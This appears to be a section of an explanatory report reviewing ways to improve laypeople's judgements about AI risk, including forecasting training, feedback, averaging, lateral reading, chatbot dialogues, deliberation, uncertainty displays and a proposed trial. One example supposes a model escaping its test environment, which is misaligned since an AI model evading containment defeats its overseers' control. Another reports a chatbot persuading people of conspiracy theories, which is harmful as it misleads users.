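Several methods have made people's judgements more accurate in experiments, but hardly any of these experiments concerned AI. Most used questions about world politics, trivia, websites or conspiracy theories, so the methods are worth trying on AI risk but may not work there.

### An hour of training

The best-tested method is a short course in probability. The Good Judgment Project, a university team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tested it in four forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Each year, volunteers chose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The team randomly assigned the volunteers to training or no training and scored their forecasts against what happened.

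The course took no more than an hour. Its most useful lesson seems to have been to start from a comparison class. A forecaster predicting whether a government will fall this year, for example, should first find out how often similar governments fall in a year, then adjust for what is special about this one. The course also covered averaging independent estimates, deciding how much to revise a forecast given new evidence, and common errors such as overconfidence.

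In the first year, people who took the course had Brier scores 10% better than those who didn't. In the next three years, the advantage was 12%, 6% and 7%. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18. Trained forecasters kept their lead through each nine-month tournament, but the team revised the course every year, so the later results don't show how long the benefit of a single hour's training lasts.

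Most of the gain probably came from better resolution, because calibration had little room to improve. According to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%, and training and teamwork together cut that to 1%.

The course also changed how people reasoned. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared the written explanations of trained and untrained forecasters and found that training made people rely more on statistics and facts, as the course had taught. In an unadjusted analysis, though, training also increased some habits associated with worse forecasts, such as relying on gut feeling. Nobody has yet run an experiment to show which changes in reasoning produced the better scores.

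These volunteers were not typical laypeople. In the later years, about 83% were men and two-thirds had some graduate education, and the analysis excluded anyone who attempted 30 or fewer questions. People less interested in forecasting might learn less from the course, or might gain more because they start further behind.

Nobody appears to have run a randomised test of this training on AI questions. The advice about comparison classes would be harder to follow for these questions, because the answer depends on which class a person picks. Todd reasonably used past rates when he hedged between AI's older trend and its faster recent one, but his forecasts still underestimated the pace of progress. For extinction, it isn't clear that any comparison class fits.

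### Feedback

In the tournaments, people who had already forecast for a year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Forecasters who returned to the same question more often did better, but they may also have been more motivated.

To improve their calibration, people need to see a pattern across many forecasts, so learning how each event turned out doesn't reliably help. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave participants a detailed summary of their calibration after each session of 200 questions. Participants' calibration improved, nearly all of it after the first summary, but the improvement carried over only modestly to other kinds of task.

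Two hundred questions are a better test of calibration than ten because small samples are misleading. Suppose a woman's 80% forecasts come true only 60% of the time. If she checks ten of them, she has about a one in six chance of seeing eight or more come true and concluding that she is well calibrated. Few people will make 200 forecasts about AI, but they could practise on last year's questions if they don't know the answers.

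Todd offers an anecdote in favour of feedback on AI forecasts. He reports that by the end of 2025 he had corrected two mistakes in his earlier forecasts and that his later ones were more accurate, but this is one person's judgment of his own progress.

People can also become better calibrated by copying someone else's caution. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each cell was a type that can indicate cancer. They judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw the answers of an AI system that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no help.

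One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy warranted. Another saw corrected probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the system's verdicts. Calibration error (the reliability part of the Brier score) fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and barely changed in the other two. But all three groups got better at telling the two types of cell apart, each by three or four percentage points.

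The participants started out overconfident, and using the cautious system seems to have made them less sure of everything. It didn't help them recognize which cells were hard to judge. The last test took place in the same session, so the drop in confidence may not have lasted. A chatbot that hedges about AI risk might improve an overconfident reader's calibration in the same way, but it would worsen an underconfident reader's.

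### Considering the opposite

People can check their own reasoning by looking for reasons they might be wrong. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people choose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and state how sure they were. Writing down a reason against their answer made their confidence more realistic, but writing down a reason in favour did not, presumably because they had already thought of those reasons.

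*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a similar instruction on opinions about the death penalty. Supporters and opponents read two studies with conflicting results. Without special instructions, each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and telling people to be fair and unbiased made no difference. The bias disappeared when people were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study equally good if its results had gone the other way.

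The second experiment measured even-handedness, not accuracy, and neither experiment shows that the habit lasts for months. The instruction is easy to adapt to AI risk. A worried reader who learns that a model escaped a test environment can ask what she would have concluded if it had stayed inside. If she would have dismissed that result as uninformative, she should be wary of treating the escape as strong evidence.

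Listing objections can also change an estimate without improving it, as the counterarguments in AI Impacts' first poll may have done. A fair test would need to use questions whose answers can be checked and ask both worried and unworried people to argue against their own positions.

### Averaging with someone else

Averaging two estimates of a quantity helps when one is too high and the other too low. Suppose one person guesses that the best model will score 30% on a test, and another guesses 60%. If it scores 40%, their errors are 10 and 20 points, but the average of their guesses is off by only five. If it scores 70%, both guesses are too low, and their average is off by 25 points, the same as the average of their errors. On average, using the average never does worse than picking one guess at random, and it often does better.

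People can get part of the benefit of averaging their estimates with others' by averaging two guesses of their own. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig asked students to guess the dates of historical events, then assume their first guess was wrong, think about why, and guess again. The average of the two guesses was about 4% more accurate than the first. Guessing twice without these instructions hardly helped, and averaging with another person's guess helped more.

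Most people don't average their estimates with other people's often enough. *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) found that people who saw someone else's estimate often chose between it and their own, when they would usually have done better to average the two. A layperson can start averaging immediately and will benefit for as long as she keeps doing it.

An AI system could supply the second estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best systems forecast about as well as superforecasters, though it last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has extrapolated since. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to show a real difference.

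Adding weaker sources to an average can make it less accurate. When the organisers combined all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question. A reader who averages her estimate with every opinion in her feed may also do worse than one who picks a few people with good track records.

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as the 2022 tournament's underestimate of AI progress. No one has tested averaging on long-range AI risk by scoring it against outcomes, and averaging two people's p(doom) estimates only makes sense if both answered the same question.

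### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar website mainly by opening new tabs to see what other sources say about the organisation behind it, a habit known as lateral reading. Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where official-looking logos and domain names often fooled them. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in less time.

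Schools can teach students to judge online sources better. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022), teachers in one American school district gave high-school students six 50-minute lessons. The 271 students who had the lessons improved more at judging online sources than 228 similar students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the classes rather than assigning them at random, so the teachers or students may have differed in other ways. The test did not measure how well students set probabilities.

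Searching the web can mislead people when the results are poor. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sites. A person who searches for the exact words of a dubious claim may mostly find other pages that repeat it.

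Readers can use lateral reading to quickly check who paid for a report on AI risk and whether the quoted expert said what the report claims. They can't use it to determine whether Hubinger's 10% estimate is right, because estimates in other reputable sources differ.

### Facts from a chatbot

A conversation with a chatbot can correct some false beliefs for months. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes experiments in which 2,190 Americans named a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence and rated how sure they were from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to it about something else.

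In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group. Afterward, 27% of the treated group were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers followed up after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. Few other methods here have such good evidence of lasting change.

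Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments to find out which part of the conversation matters.

| What the chatbot did | Experiment | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Argued with facts, as before | 1 | 10.9 |
| Informed people without trying to persuade them | 1 | 11.6 |
| Argued with facts in about half as many words | 1 | 13.8 |
| Argued after a warning that it would try to change their minds | 1 | 9.1 |
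| Tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 1 | 3.8 |
| Argued with facts, as before | 2 | 14.6 |
| Sent one message that answered the person's own reasons | 2 | 11.8 |
| Talked about something unrelated | 2 | 1.4 |

Only removing the facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. A single tailored message produced about 79% of the effect after adjusting for initial belief, so a well-informed friend or a good question-and-answer page might work nearly as well. People with low trust in AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less.

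Because nearly all popular conspiracy theories are false, believing them less usually makes people more accurate. In the second experiment, belief fell from 80.5% to 65.9% on average. Someone who made that change on a false claim would improve her Brier score on it from 0.65 to 0.43, though she would still do better by saying 50%.

Factual claims have this effect whether or not they are true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that the total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated the arguments of a chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as stronger than those of one that argued against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage, leaving people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

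Nobody seems to have tested these dialogues on beliefs about AI risk. They should work for factual mistakes, such as thinking that most researchers put the chance of extinction above 50%. A chatbot can't correct a person's p(doom) in the same way, because its designers would first have to decide what the correct figure is.

### Deliberation

Deliberation gives ordinary people more time and better information than a standard poll does. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, then give them balanced briefing material. Participants discuss the material in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree, then answer the original survey questions again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, meets for longer and ends with recommendations.

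In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States together online to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. In early 2024, 60 Belgians chosen by lot met over three weekends to say what they wanted from AI and from European policy on it. These exercises can show what people want once they have thought about a subject, but neither was designed to test whether participants' forecasts about AI became more accurate.

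Changes of opinion and gains in knowledge are separate results, even when they happen together. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes a 1994 British deliberative poll on crime. The share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%, and participants also answered more factual questions correctly. The better answers are direct evidence of learning. The change of opinion may have resulted from that learning, but organisers who disliked prisons would have welcomed it even if it had not.

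Knowing more about AI risk doesn't necessarily make a person better calibrated. After a weekend of briefings, someone can know what instrumental convergence means and who signed which statement, but be far too sure of what will happen by 2035. To measure calibration, an assembly on AI risk would need to score participants' forecasts as well as their factual knowledge.

Discussion can bring people's views closer together without making them more accurate. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups from their own city. Most Boulder groups became more liberal and most Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Members of each group also agreed more with one another, even when they answered privately. Deliberative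 polls try to prevent this with mixed groups and trained moderators. These measures would be especially important for an event on extinction that attracts mostly worried people.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students factual questions with numerical answers and let some see the others' estimates, without discussion, before revising their own. Seeing the estimates brought the students' answers closer together and made the students more confident, but it didn't make the group more accurate.

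In a citizens' jury, the briefing may matter more than the discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, followed an Australian jury on the future of a road through a rainforest. Most of the change in jurors' attitudes came while they were visiting the site, reading, and hearing from witnesses, before they began to deliberate. This was only one small jury, but it suggests that whoever writes the briefing strongly influences the result.

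Balance is hard to define for AI risk, because giving two sides equal space could overstate or understate either one. Organisers could ask a worried expert and a sceptical one to approve every page, much as the adversarial collaboration required rival experts to understand each other's reasons. They could also write two briefings that both experts accept and assign one to each group at random. If the groups ended up with very different estimates, the choice of briefing would have affected the outcome more than the deliberation did.

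### Showing the whole spread

Journalists could also help readers judge better by presenting expert opinion more fully. Articles usually give one number or quote one expert from each side. The table shows what else they could include.

| | Usual article | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | "Experts say 10%" | Median of 5% among 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 |
| Spread | One worried expert and one sceptic | Middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% |
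| Question | Not stated | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline or conditions |
| Other groups | Not stated | For extinction by 2100, superforecasters said 0.38% and AI specialists 3% |
| Past accuracy | Not stated | Superforecasters gave 9.7% on average to four AI results that happened, and experts gave 24.6% |

Some evidence suggests that charts showing uncertainty help people make better decisions. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had people decide when to leave for a bus. People chose better when a chart showed the range of likely arrival times, for example as dots that each represented an equally likely time. A newspaper could draw 100 dots to represent researchers' answers on extinction, so that readers see both the cluster near zero and the long tail of high estimates.

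Unlike bus passengers, readers of an article on extinction don't soon find out whether they were right. Each dot on the AI chart would also represent a researcher's opinion, instead of a possible arrival time as on the bus chart. A reader could mistake five dots above 70% for a 5% chance of extinction, so the chart would need a caption defining the dots.

Listing each group's past accuracy could also mislead. A reader who sees that superforecasters did worse on the four AI results may trust the specialists about extinction, although the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-range accuracy and views on long-range risk. The display should include that finding, and probably also the fact that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

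No published experiment seems to have tested such a display on AI risk. The display would very likely improve people's knowledge of what experts think, since even a simple consensus message does that. But Koehler's experiment on false balance suggests that a good chart may lose its effect when two vivid quotations are printed beside it.

### A trial for AI risk

A trial could compare these methods with ordinary persuasion. Researchers might recruit 2,000 laypeople and proceed as follows:

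1. Everyone gives a p(doom) for a stated outcome, date and set of conditions, and says how confident they are in it.
2. Everyone gives probabilities for 20 AI questions that will resolve within three months, with a confidence rating for each.
3. Everyone guesses what share of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something as bad.
4. The researchers randomly assign 500 people each to training with feedback on old AI questions, the fuller display, a persuasive message about AI risk, or an article on an unrelated subject.
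5. Everyone answers all the questions again.
6. Three months later, the researchers score both sets of forecasts and ask 20 new questions, with no training material or display in view.

The persuasive message shows how scores change when people are persuaded without being trained. If it improves scores as much as training does, the improvement reflects a shift in people's beliefs rather than better judgement. The Harvard event had no such comparison.

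The short-range questions could resemble those in existing surveys. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* includes one about OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. When forecasters answered, the best score was 24.5%. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, and the actual figure was 72.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute puts similar questions to experts, superforecasters and the public, so a trial could reuse its wording and compare laypeople with the experts and superforecasters.

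Besides asking about AI test scores, the researchers should include questions on which the dramatic answer has often been wrong, such as whether unemployment will rise sharply, and repeat the trial in several quarters. AI has progressed quickly, so on test scores alone, a message that made participants expect more of everything would have improved their forecasts in most recent quarters.

A good method would make people more confident in forecasts that prove right than in those that prove wrong, rather than simply raising or lowering their confidence overall. The three-month follow-up would test whether they could still do this on new questions.

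The next table uses invented figures for three equal groups of participants, in which each person gives the same probability to all 20 questions. The persuasive message raises everyone's probability by 15 points, while the other method moves the highest and lowest groups 15 points towards the middle.

| Invented example | Low group | Middle group | High group | Average | Brier score if 8 of 20 events happen | Brier score if 14 of 20 happen |
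|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 40% | 70% | 40% | 0.300 | 0.360 |
| After the persuasive message | 25% | 55% | 85% | 55% | 0.323 | 0.293 |
| After the other method | 25% | 40% | 55% | 40% | 0.255 | 0.315 |

If eight of the 20 events happen, the persuasive message has made people less accurate and the other method has made them more accurate. A study that recorded only the average forecast would show a 15-point effect for the message and no effect for the other method, even though only the other method improved accuracy.

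If 14 events happen, the message produces the best scores of all, but only because events happened to go in the direction it pushed people. Its information is no better than before, so one quarter's results can't show whether the message improves calibration.

The other method improves the average score by 0.045 in both cases, which looks impressive until one sees why. When each person gives one probability to every question, the calibration error averaged over the group has two parts:

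average calibration error = (average forecast − share of events that happened)² + spread of the forecasts

The spread is the average squared distance between each person's forecast and the group's average. Moving people towards that average shrinks the spread from 0.060 to 0.015, which improves the score by 0.045 whatever the outcome. The researchers could get the same result by telling participants what everyone else had said. In the second case, the high group had been exactly right at 70%, so conforming made their forecasts worse.

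Even if a method moves people with extreme views in either direction closer to the evidence, it may have taught them only where the middle is. Something similar happened in the blood-cell experiment, where participants adopted the AI system's caution without learning which cells warranted it.

A fifth group could help separate conformity from learning. Its members would see only the other participants' average forecasts, with no evidence, training or information about experts. A method that did no better than this group would have shown only the benefit of agreement. The researchers should also check resolution on the new questions at the follow-up, because people who have learned something should give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. In the invented example, nobody does this, and resolution is zero before and after.

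Laypeople may do well to move their beliefs towards the median view of people who know more, but they will also adopt any errors those people share.
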